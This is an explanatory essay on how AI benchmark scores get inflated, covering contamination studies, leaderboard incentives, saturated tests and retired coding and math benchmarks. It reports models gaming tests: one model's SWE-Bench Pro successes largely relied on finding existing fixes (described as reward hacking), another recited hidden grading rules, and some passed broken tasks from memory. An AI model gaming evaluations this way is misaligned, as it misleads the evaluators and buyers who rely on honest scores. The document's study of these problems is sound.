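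Labs might not always rank their models honestly. A lab with a strong proprietary model and a slightly weaker open-weight one may care most about winning the open-weight ranking. If it honestly ranks the proprietary model first, an unlucky score for that model would lower the open-weight model's score too. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the correction separately within each ranking, which would remove the reason to lie but could put the same two models in different orders on different lists.

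The results generously assume that all voters share the same tastes and follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, that every pair of models gets the same number of votes, and that all the models enter at once. On a live site, a lab could add copies one at a time and rank each new one above the last until one scored well by chance.

Hays and colleagues also leave out private testing. Their model assumes that every entry appears in the public ranking, but when a lab tests 27 variants in private and releases one, only that one appears. For this case they suggest that the platform score the released model only on fresh votes. Private tests would then do no harm, and could even help labs rank their own models correctly. Arena's published rules require fresh votes before the "preliminary" label comes off, but they don't require Arena to discard votes from private testing. Arena could do so without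 much trouble; in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores in four rankings using only votes cast since the start of that month.

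## How inflated are published scores?

Labs can raise a score in many ways without improving the model, but that doesn't show how much they do so. Attempts to measure inflation seem at first to conflict. As far as outsiders can tell, leading labs report their scores accurately, yet recent models do much worse on some well-known tests once researchers change the questions.

### Do labs report their scores accurately?

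Independent checks of labs' own scores come weeks or months after a model's release, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026). Epoch AI checked such scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested and compared the published score with the score from its own test.

| Model | Developer | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference (points) | Epoch's standard error (points) |
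|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
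| Mistral Large | Mistral | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. Even the gap for Llama 4 Maverick, the model at the center of the Arena dispute, is only one standard error.

A lab could still have exaggerated a little and passed this check. Epoch treated a difference as significant only if it was nearly twice the standard error, or about 4 to 6 points. That threshold is probably too lenient, because most of the standard error comes from the small number of questions, and the labs and Epoch used the same ones. Six of the seven developers that had published a score reported a higher one than Epoch found, and the average difference across the seven was 1.1 points in the developers' favor. (For the eighth, Mistral, Epoch used a score from an outside evaluator that Mistral endorsed.) If each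 developer's score were equally likely to be above or below Epoch's, at least six of the seven would be above it about one time in 16. A slightly favorable test setup could explain an average difference of 1.1 points.

Epoch's check covers one model per developer and one simple test. Multiple-choice questions leave little room for differences in setup, unlike agent tests such as AutomationBench. Epoch also used the same questions as the labs, so a model that had learned the answers in training would have scored just as well in Epoch's run.

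### Do models do better on the tests that labs advertise?

If labs train their models for the tests they advertise, those models should look more capable on advertised tests than on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for this pattern in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind paid for the study and is one of the labs it examines.

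Their method puts models and benchmarks on a single scale:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year.

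To look for gaming, Ho and colleagues compared two groups of benchmarks. At least one of eight major labs had published a score on each of the nine benchmarks in the first group, which included FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. None of the labs had published a score on any of the ten in the second group. They used only benchmarks created since 2024 so that the groups would be similarly difficult. They estimated each model's capability separately from each group, with one shared benchmark in both to keep the scales comparable, and then repeated this with different shared benchmarks.

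On average, models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the advertised tests, equivalent to between two and three months of progress. Ho and colleagues checked whether chance could explain this gap by repeatedly splitting the benchmarks at random. Random splits produced a gap that large between 10% and 37% of the time, depending on the shared benchmark, so the result is not statistically significant.

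But the test could easily have missed a sizable effect. If the gaps from random splits follow a bell curve, their average p-value of 0.22 implies a standard deviation of about 0.1 units. A true gap would then have to be about 0.27 units, or half a year of progress, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The study's top ten models all lay within about 0.2 units of each other, so the test could have missed inflation large enough to reorder them.

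The formula also can't detect inflation that all models share, however large. If every model gained equally from preparing for the advertised tests, the fit would give those tests a lower difficulty (D) and leave the capability estimates unchanged. A null result is therefore some evidence against large differences in gaming between models, but little evidence of how much labs prepare overall.

### What happens when researchers change the questions?

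For most models, developers don't publish how much of a test appears in the training data (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). So researchers write new questions that closely resemble the old ones and check whether scores fall.

An early example is GSM1k, from *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). It is modeled on GSM8K, a popular set of math word problems for children. People wrote 1,205 new problems without help from AI, matching the originals on the number of steps and the size of the answers. Human testers solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was no harder. Models still scored up to 8 points lower on it. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did consistently worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on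 both sets.

The leading models may have done well because their developers kept test questions out of the training data, or because the models were strong enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. The researchers leaned toward the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of inflation, and Mistral was unlikely to have cleaned the data for just that model.

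A newer study, *VeRA* (2026), supports that explanation and also suggests that the leaders' good result depended on an easy test. Cheng, Liu and colleagues tested 16 models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had an AI model turn each old problem into a small program that produces new versions, with different numbers and wording, and calculates the answers. Human experts checked 220 of the harder problems and accepted all of them. The table gives the models' average scores. AIME is an American mathematics competition for high school students, and Beyond-AIME is a less widely used set of problems that are at least as hard.

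| Test | Original problems | New versions | Change (points) | Models that scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.4 | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 | 16 of 16 |

GSM8K has circulated more widely than any of the other tests, but 2025 models no longer need memorized answers to solve its problems. Scores fell only on the tests that are both hard and well known, and the drop was twice as large on the one that had been public a year longer.

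New numbers can also make a problem harder, for example by breaking a shortcut that worked in the original. The small change on Beyond-AIME suggests that this effect is minor, and the 2024 and 2025 problems were edited to a similar degree. A stronger check would use problems published after all the models had finished training, where changing the numbers should not lower scores. Cheng and colleagues suggest that check for future work. Most of them work at ByteDance, which made Beyond-AIME and three of the models.

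Something similar seems to be happening with coding tests. In May 2026, the startup Datacurve released DeepSWE, a test with 113 tasks. According to Epoch AI, the tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were never added to the public projects, which limits contamination. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that models with similar scores on the older SWE-Bench Pro scored further apart on DeepSWE, where GPT-5.5 led by 16 points. The two tests contain different tasks, so the wider gaps don't show how much the older scores were inflated.

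By November, scores on DeepSWE itself looked less reliable. MaxxBench, a variant, makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested two recent Chinese models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. This comparison has no equivalent of Beyond-AIME, so some of the drop may be because MaxxBench's tasks are harder.

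The same study found a more direct sign of contamination in Kimi K3.1 Pro. One task in Terminal-Bench, another coding test, requires a harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify the range of each voice. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden grading code checks. While solving tasks normally, it mentioned apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An AI judge counted these mentions, and the result doesn't show how many points the model gained.

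Comparing public and secret questions from the same test is simpler but can mislead. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public questions and 112 secret ones. Across 28 models, scores were 3.8 points lower on the public questions, the opposite of what inflation would produce. But the project began running models only in July 2026, so many of them had probably finished training before the public questions appeared. The researchers say this isn't a test of contamination. The gap more likely reflects harder public questions, which shows why GSM1k's creators took such care to match difficulty.

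### How much comes from practice?

Testing models on changed questions can fail to reveal the benefit of practice, because that benefit carries over to new questions of the same type. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured this benefit using 56 base models, which have not had the additional training that turns them into products.

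They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers' reports began to mention practices such as mixing question-and-answer data into early training. Newer models often use more computing power, so the comparison has to adjust for that:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log F − c) + θN

F is the computing power used in training, r is the score from random guessing, and c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power.

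That advantage was 7 points on MMLU, the college-level exam, and 19 points on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The advantage shrank to half a point on each test, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Older models improved far more, presumably because many newer ones had already been trained on similar questions. The researchers also reproduced the advantage by training only some of the older models on the practice questions, which put those models ahead by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K.

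Memorized answers probably don't explain the gap. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had almost no advantage under that method. When the researchers presented the same questions with a list of lettered options, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Memorizing the questions should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had mostly become better at the multiple-choice format.

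Most of the 7 points on MMLU count as inflation, because the exam is supposed to measure knowledge. The 19 points on GSM8K are harder to classify, since the practice may have made the models better at math. After the study's adjustment, models trained with more computing power still did better, but the improvement at a given amount of computing power was only about a sixth as large.

These models date from 2024 or earlier. More recently, *Don’t Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* found that training models for SWE-bench brought little or no gain on other coding tasks.

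This is consistent with Epoch's finding that labs report accurately. A lab can train a model on thousands of practice questions, run the public test once under ordinary settings and publish the exact score. Anyone who repeats the run will get about the same result. Such training is also consistent with the null result in *A Rosetta Stone*. If all the labs practice multiple choice and coding, their scores may rise together, both on the tests they advertise and on those they don't.

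### Do scores predict performance on longer work?

Practice matters less to a buyer if a higher score still means a model can do more work. Ho and colleagues estimated models' capability from many benchmarks and compared the estimates with measurements by METR, an organization that evaluates the length of tasks AI models can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person. The capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in task length (on a logarithmic scale) among models the researchers had set aside for checking.

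Single benchmarks did worse, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data. GPQA Diamond reached 75%, but SWE-bench Verified predicted task length less well than guessing the average for every model. That may reflect specialization as well as inflation, since Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability would suggest, and some Gemini models did worse.

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems, which are closer to real work than exams are but still simpler than most jobs. The comparison also covers several years of models with vastly different abilities, so a few months' worth of inflation would hardly affect such a strong correlation. That much inflation could still matter a lot to someone choosing between two models released in the same month. By the study's own conversion, even the 0.12-unit gap between advertised and other tests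 is equivalent to completing tasks that are about 56% longer.

### Are leading labs' scores less inflated?

In Cheng and colleagues' study, the drop on AIME 2024 varied widely between models. The reported margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, though part of that is chance, since the test has only 30 problems. MiniMax M2, from a smaller Chinese developer, lost 29 points and also had the largest drop on AIME 2025. GLM-4.6, another Chinese model, fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth. The rankings of the 16 models before and after still had a correlation of 0.81, so the original scores had some value as a ranking.

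Chinese developers also differ a lot from each other. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four of their base models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers let each model keep writing after it had answered a question, and checked whether it reproduced other test questions word for word, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, an old programming test, while DeepSeek's model reproduced 9%. The Baidu model also reproduced a spelling mistake from one of the official solutions.

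The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting every reproduced question as wrong.

| Base model | Developer | Original average | Average without credit for leaked questions | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 85.2 | 68.6 | −16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 80.0 | 75.0 | −5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 79.9 | 78.6 | −1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 78.0 | 76.5 | −1.5 |

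The correction moves ERNIE from first place to last, but it is harsh, because a model could have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. If each model could have solved 80% of its leaked questions unaided, ERNIE's score would be inflated by about 3 points and it would still come first. It loses first place only if that share is below about 65%. On the other hand, the method misses any question that a model learned but didn't recite, so the true amount of contamination may be higher.

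Outsiders can't run this test on the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google because those labs don't release the base versions. The limited evidence suggests that their scores are less inflated by remembered answers than some of their followers' scores, partly because a stronger model gains less from a leak. But their scores are still inflated to some degree, since all 16 models in Cheng and colleagues' study, including models from all three labs, lost points on both years of AIME.

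Leading models can also score higher because of weaknesses in a test that have nothing to do with training. *SWE-ABS* (2026) found that stricter checking of answers cut the scores of the top five agents on SWE-bench Verified by an average of 14.6 points. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-Bench Pro relied on finding the existing fix instead of working one out. Jain works at Cursor, which sells a rival coding product, but the score did fall sharply once the model could no longer look up the answers.

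## When do scores stop telling good systems apart?

A test can fail to show which model is better even when nobody has inflated the scores. If two models score 97%, the test may be too easy for them, or the 3% they miss may be questions with wrong official answers. If one scores 97% and the other 95%, the gap may be due to chance. Sometimes the models really are about equally good.

Harder questions help when a test is saturated, corrections help when its answer key has errors, and more questions help when luck obscures real differences between models. If the models are equally good at what the test measures, no test of that ability will separate them, and a buyer may as well choose on price.

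### How large a gap can luck produce?

GPQA Diamond, the science test on which Epoch AI checked labs' published scores, has 198 questions. Another 198 questions of the same kind would give a model a slightly different score. The standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the model's score and n is the number of questions. For a score of 90%, that is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198), or about 2.1 points. If two models around this level each answer a separate set of 198 questions, the gap between their scores has a standard error of 3.0 points (2.1 × √2). By the usual 95% standard, the gap must be 1.96 times as large as that, or about 5.9 points, to count as evidence that one model is better. Scores of 93% and 88% would not be far enough apart.

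Usually both models answer the same questions, so an easy set helps both and much of the luck cancels out. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't show which is better. Suppose model A answers 184 questions correctly and model B answers 174, a gap of about 5 points. If A alone gets 14 questions right and B alone gets 4, the standard error of the gap is

√(14 + 4 − 10²/198) / 198,

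or 2.1 points, so a gap of 4.1 points is enough and A passes. But if A alone gets 22 right and B alone gets 12, the same 5-point gap falls short of the 5.7 points required. Readers of a launch table can't tell these cases apart, because it gives only the totals.

Luck affects scores more on small tests. Tier 4, the hardest part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, originally had 50 problems, 48 of them secret. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 19%, with a standard error of 6 points. On the 290 secret problems in the easier tiers, the standard error is 3 points.

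A model can also solve different problems when it takes the same test twice. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro with somewhat different setups. The model solved six problems in each run, including two that it missed in the other.

GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had access to, and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that even this 30-point gap was not statistically significant. By an exact test, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time if both sets were equally hard for the model.

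### Why does a fixed test lose information?

As models approach the maximum score on a test, the same improvement in capability raises their scores by less. Under the S-shaped formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, an improvement that raises one model's score from 50% to 62% would raise another's from 90% to 94%, and a third's from 97.6% to 98.5%. Random error in the scores also shrinks near the maximum, but more slowly, so detecting the same difference in capability between two models takes about 2.8 times as many questions when they score around 90% as when they score around 50%, and about 11 times as many around 97.6%.

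Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this decline with a model in which

score = q + ξ + ε/B.

Here q is latent capability, ξ is bias from causes such as contamination, and ε is random error. B is the test's validity, which adds up what each question contributes to telling the leading models apart:

B = sum over all questions of ω × φ(θ − c) × (1 − z).

In this formula, ω is a question's weight, θ is its difficulty and c is the capability of the leading models. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked or become a training target. The function φ is highest when θ equals c, so a question is most informative when its difficulty matches the leading models' capability. Those models all get much easier questions right and much harder ones wrong.

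Suppose a test has 60 easy questions with a difficulty of 0, 30 medium ones at 2 and 10 hard ones at 4. Esposito and Zhang don't specify the exact shape of φ, so the table uses one derived from the S-shaped formula, with a perfectly matched question contributing 1. It also assumes equal weights and no leaks.

| Capability of the leading models | Validity (B) | Share of B from the 10 hard questions | Random error compared with the first row |
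|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 1% | 1.0 times |
| 2 | 59 | 7% | 1.2 times |
| 4 | 27 | 37% | 2.7 times |
| 6 | 7 | 61% | 10.6 times |

In the last row, the test still has 100 questions, but ten of them provide most of its information. The error probably grows more slowly than the model predicts. In standard test theory, random error depends on the square root of the information, which would make the last figure about 3.3.

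A test maker can add harder questions, but Esposito and Zhang argue that each round of replacements costs more than the last, by a growing amount. Anyone writing a question that the best models get wrong has to know the field deeply, understand how models fail and be able to defend the official answer. Few people can do all of this, and hiring thousands of less expert writers would mostly produce questions that the models can already answer.

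The paper's evidence is pay data from micro1, which supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who typically earn more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs. That premium was about 28 percentage points larger for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. Esposito is micro1's chief economist, and the company would benefit from the greater spending on expert-written tests that the paper recommends. The data show that harder work pays more, but they don't show that the cost of a good question rises faster and faster as models improve.

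Test makers can sometimes avoid writing questions. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 unsolved mathematics problems from an existing list of 652. The proof-checking program Lean judges the answers, so nobody has to know them in advance. For now, this test is too hard to separate most models. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. Astra's two proofs are real achievements but weak evidence that it is the best of the five. If two equally good models solved two problems between them, one or the other would get both half the time.

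Esposito and Zhang also expect companies to spend too little on good tests, because a test's maker captures only part of its value. Suppose a better test would cost $2 million to build and would be worth a total of $10 million to the people who read its scores. If the maker can earn only 15% of that value, it would lose $500,000 by building the test.

### How did SWE-bench Verified wear out?

SWE-bench Verified was retired 18 months after its launch. The original SWE-bench gave models bug reports from 12 open-source projects and ran each project's own tests on the fixes. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of those tasks, with three reviewers per task. OpenAI then removed 68.3% of them, mostly because the description was too vague or the tests could reject a valid fix.

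On August 13, 2024, OpenAI released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. Its GPT-4o model solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. OpenAI warned that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training, since the code was public.

By February 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. On February 23, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other labs to do the same, citing faulty tests and contamination (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

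OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. In one task, for example, a correct fix fails unless it names a function "get_annotation". In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

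The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, only three points above the record. Flaws in the test may therefore explain much of the slowdown.

OpenAI checked for contamination by using GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, the model recalled the project's release notes and correctly identified a setting that the hidden tests required.

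When a bug description leaves out something the tests require, a model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage over one that can only reason about the bug. A rise from 81% to 84% could then mean that the new model has memorized more fixes.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may also have had a strategic motive, because contamination can make rivals, especially open-source ones, look better. But OpenAI's evidence showed contamination in its own models too, and it soon withdrew support from the replacement it had recommended.

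That replacement was SWE-Bench Pro. On its 731 public tasks, the leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and retracted the recommendation. If models failed every broken task, none could score much above 70%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of them. Some of the broken tasks have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. These made up 4% of the benchmark according to OpenAI's AI-assisted review, and 9% according to its human reviewers. Memory, lucky guesses and published fixes may explain the other passes on broken tasks.

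Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, dates this second reversal to July 2026 and complains that OpenAI published its findings without labels for individual tasks. Outsiders therefore can't use the audits to recalculate old scores on the sound tasks alone. Ganhotra also notes that labs kept reporting scores on these benchmarks while warning in footnotes that models may have memorized some of the answers.

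### How did FrontierMath go from 5% to 98%?

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 with unpublished problems because models were becoming too good for older mathematics tests. The leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems, and the mathematician Terence Tao thought models might not solve the hardest ones for several years. This account comes from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

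Epoch added Tier 4 in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems, typically by condensing a few weeks of research into a question that a computer could grade. Epoch wrote on its website that some of the problems might resist AI for decades. Fourteen months later, AI models had solved every problem still in the test.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
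|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | about 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

The version of FrontierMath matters because the original had many errors. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grader had been rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem, and that another problem was misstated. On May 11, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems. According to 量子位, the review began after OpenAI came across more errors than expected. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 screened the problems, and mathematicians checked the ones the models flagged.

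Epoch AI released the corrected version of FrontierMath on June 12. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the final share of problems with errors at 42%. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43.

These errors deflated scores. If all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems had wrong official answers, a perfect solver would have scored about 62% on the original version, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would have been about 60% of the highest possible score. So part of the jump from 38% to 83% probably came from the corrections, though the later models were clearly better too.

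Two of the 43 remaining problems are public, and Astra's 97.6% matches 40 correct answers on the 41 secret ones. With so few problems, each is worth 2.4 points, which is the difference between Claude Fable 5's 90.2% in the table and its 87.8% in OpenAI's launch table.

量子位 reported that Astra also solved the only problem that no model had solved before, and that Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated. OpenAI called it saturated too in its launch announcement. A better model could now beat Astra by only one problem.

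Most of the saturation here seems to come from real progress rather than heavy preparation for the test. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro had each solved a larger share of the problems OpenAI hadn't seen than of those it had. There are too few problems to rule out a small advantage from access, but these results show no sign of a large one.

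### Are the leading models about equally good?

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on both of the firm's main indices, at about 40% of Fable's cost on the general index and 60% on the coding index. A tie across many tests is better evidence of equality than a tie on one saturated test, but an average can hide differences. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch's overall index had Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra set a record in mathematics, while Fable led by 167 to 164 in software engineering, so a mathematician and a software company might reasonably choose different models.

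*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* suggests why labs might end up close overall but good at different things. In its model, each lab divides its investment among several capabilities, such as coding and writing. A lab's payoff is its average chance of beating its rivals, weighted by the importance of each capability, minus the cost of its investment. Returns diminish, so a lab that is far ahead gains less from another dollar than one that is behind.

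Suppose that each doubling of a lab's total investment adds the same amount to its model's capability. If one lab has invested $10 billion and its rival $5 billion, the leader might win 67% of their head-to-head votes on a site like Arena. After each invests another $5 billion, the leader would win 60%, and after another $5 billion each, 57%. Its lead shrinks even though it matches its rival's new spending. The lead would stay the same if the leader kept its total investment at twice its rival's.

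The model predicts that labs can end up with the same strengths if they all turn investment into capabilities in the same way. Labs can still specialize if one gets more from investing in coding and another gets more from investing in writing.

A study of Arena's ratings, covering 422 models from 59 organizations, found that the top is getting more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the tenth shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth by 66%. The number of labs with a model within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold, so the crowding isn't just due to labs entering more models.

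Labs improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. For every extra 10 points a lab trailed the leader by in a category, its next release gained about 4.8 more points there. The pattern held for 10 of the 12 labs with enough releases to measure. A score that is low partly because of bad luck tends to rise the next time anyway, but the researchers' checks suggest that luck doesn't explain the whole pattern.

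Some differences between labs have lasted. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and extended conversations and relatively weak in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had a different pattern. In 29 of 104 combinations of lab and category, the lab was always stronger or always weaker than its overall rating would suggest, across all quarters. However, the differences are smaller in more recent data.

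Arena ratings could bunch together even if the models still differed a lot on harder work, so the shrinking gaps don't prove that the models have become equally capable. If visitors mostly ask questions that every leading model handles well, they will vote almost at random, or for the style they prefer. The study's eight categories include one for difficult questions, but voters still have to notice which answer is better.

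The study also examined customers' behavior by matching Arena's ratings to traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Models within 150 points of the leader handled 70% of the text, measured in tokens. Usage became less concentrated between January 2025 and August 2026, as the "effective number" of labs in use grew 2.7-fold. This measure counts two labs with equal shares as 2 and two labs with a 90–10 split as about 1.2.

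That spread could arise because customers choose different models for different jobs, or because they consider several models good enough and choose among them on price. OpenRouter handles only part of AI use, and software automatically chooses the model for some of its traffic. The data also can't show that leaderboards caused any of these trends.

### Can stricter scoring revive a saturated test?

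Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* in November 2026. The leading models answered 96% to 98% of its questions correctly on a single try, so the test was nearly saturated by that measure from the start. The models averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

Asking each question several times can separate models that have the same score. Say two models both score 97% on a test. One always answers the same 97% of questions correctly and always fails the rest. The other can answer every question but makes a random slip 3% of the time. If a question counts only when a model gets it right five times in a row, the first model still scores 97%, while the second drops to about 86% (0.97⁵). A company that runs the same task thousands of times a day would want to know which model it was buying, because it could work around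 the first model's fixed weaknesses once it had found them, while the second model's slips could turn up anywhere.

The lower average leaves room for models to differ, but if all the leading models scored close to 86%, the stricter test would separate them no better than the original. Requiring consistency saves the test maker from writing a whole new test, but it can't show which model would do better on harder questions or fix a wrong answer key.

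## Why might labs spend too much on raising scores?

When two models are nearly tied, a little extra preparation can lift one above the other. A lab may pay for that preparation even if it barely improves the model, because a higher rank brings customers, funding and attention.

Suppose a lab spends $20 million preparing a model for a coding benchmark. Its higher rank takes $50 million of profit from a rival, and the preparation makes the model better by an amount worth $5 million to its users. The lab comes out well ahead. But the $50 million only moved from one company to another, so for labs and users together, $20 million bought $5 million of improvement. A lab spends too much, in this sense, when the spending pays only because it overtakes a rival and would not pay for the better model alone. (If the customers who switch get a model that suits them better, that is a real gain and belongs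 with the $5 million.)

The $15 million lost in this example is pure waste, like the cost of useless education in Spence's model. Research can also be misdirected without being wasted. Suppose the $20 million had made the model worth $25 million more to users. The gain would exceed the cost, but if spending the same money on a skill that no benchmark measures would have added $40 million, users are still $15 million worse off than they could have been.

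### A race that can't settle

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, describe the competition as a game. Each lab has a model with a latent capability θ, which the other labs know but the benchmark's designer does not. Each lab chooses an effort e, the amount of training it gives the model for this particular test. Capability and effort together produce a score, v(θ, e). The lab ranked first receives a reward R(1), the second R(2), and so on, and each lab pays for its own effort:

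payoff = R(rank) − c(e)

The game assumes that a more capable model scores higher with the same amount of training, and that further training raises the score by less and less. It also assumes that the extra training a weaker lab needs to match a stronger lab's score never shrinks as that score rises. An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no lab would want to change how much it trains after seeing what the others chose.

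Chen and colleagues prove that any stable outcome of this game ranks the models correctly. If a weaker lab were ahead, the stronger lab could reach the same score with no more extra training than the weaker lab had used to overtake it. If the higher place was worth that training to the weaker lab, it would also be worth it to the stronger lab, which would therefore have taken it.

An outcome can be stable only if no lab trains for the test. The lab in last place gains nothing from training that leaves it last, so it stops. The lab above it can then keep its place without training, so it stops too, and the same reasoning applies to each lab up to first place.

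Often even that outcome is unstable. Let e be the training that the lab ranked r needs to overtake the lab just above it when nobody else trains. If

c(e) < R(r−1) − R(r)

for any lab on the list, that lab does better by training, and the game has no stable outcome at all.

The race therefore starts when one rank brings a much larger reward than the next, or when models are so close that overtaking takes little effort. A single prize for first place gives the runner-up a strong reason to train, while rewards that fall gently from rank to rank give nobody much reason. In a few places the paper's text attributes the race to "flat" rewards, which contradicts its own theorem.

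### Two labs that can't rest

Suppose first place pays 100, second place pays 60 and each training step costs 1. Lab A has the better model, and lab B needs 18 more steps than A to overtake it. These rewards and costs are invented, but the 18 steps are the paper's estimate for Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Each step used eight examples, so 144 practice questions were enough to swap two models. (A separate calculation in the paper puts the figure for one pair at 13.7 steps.)

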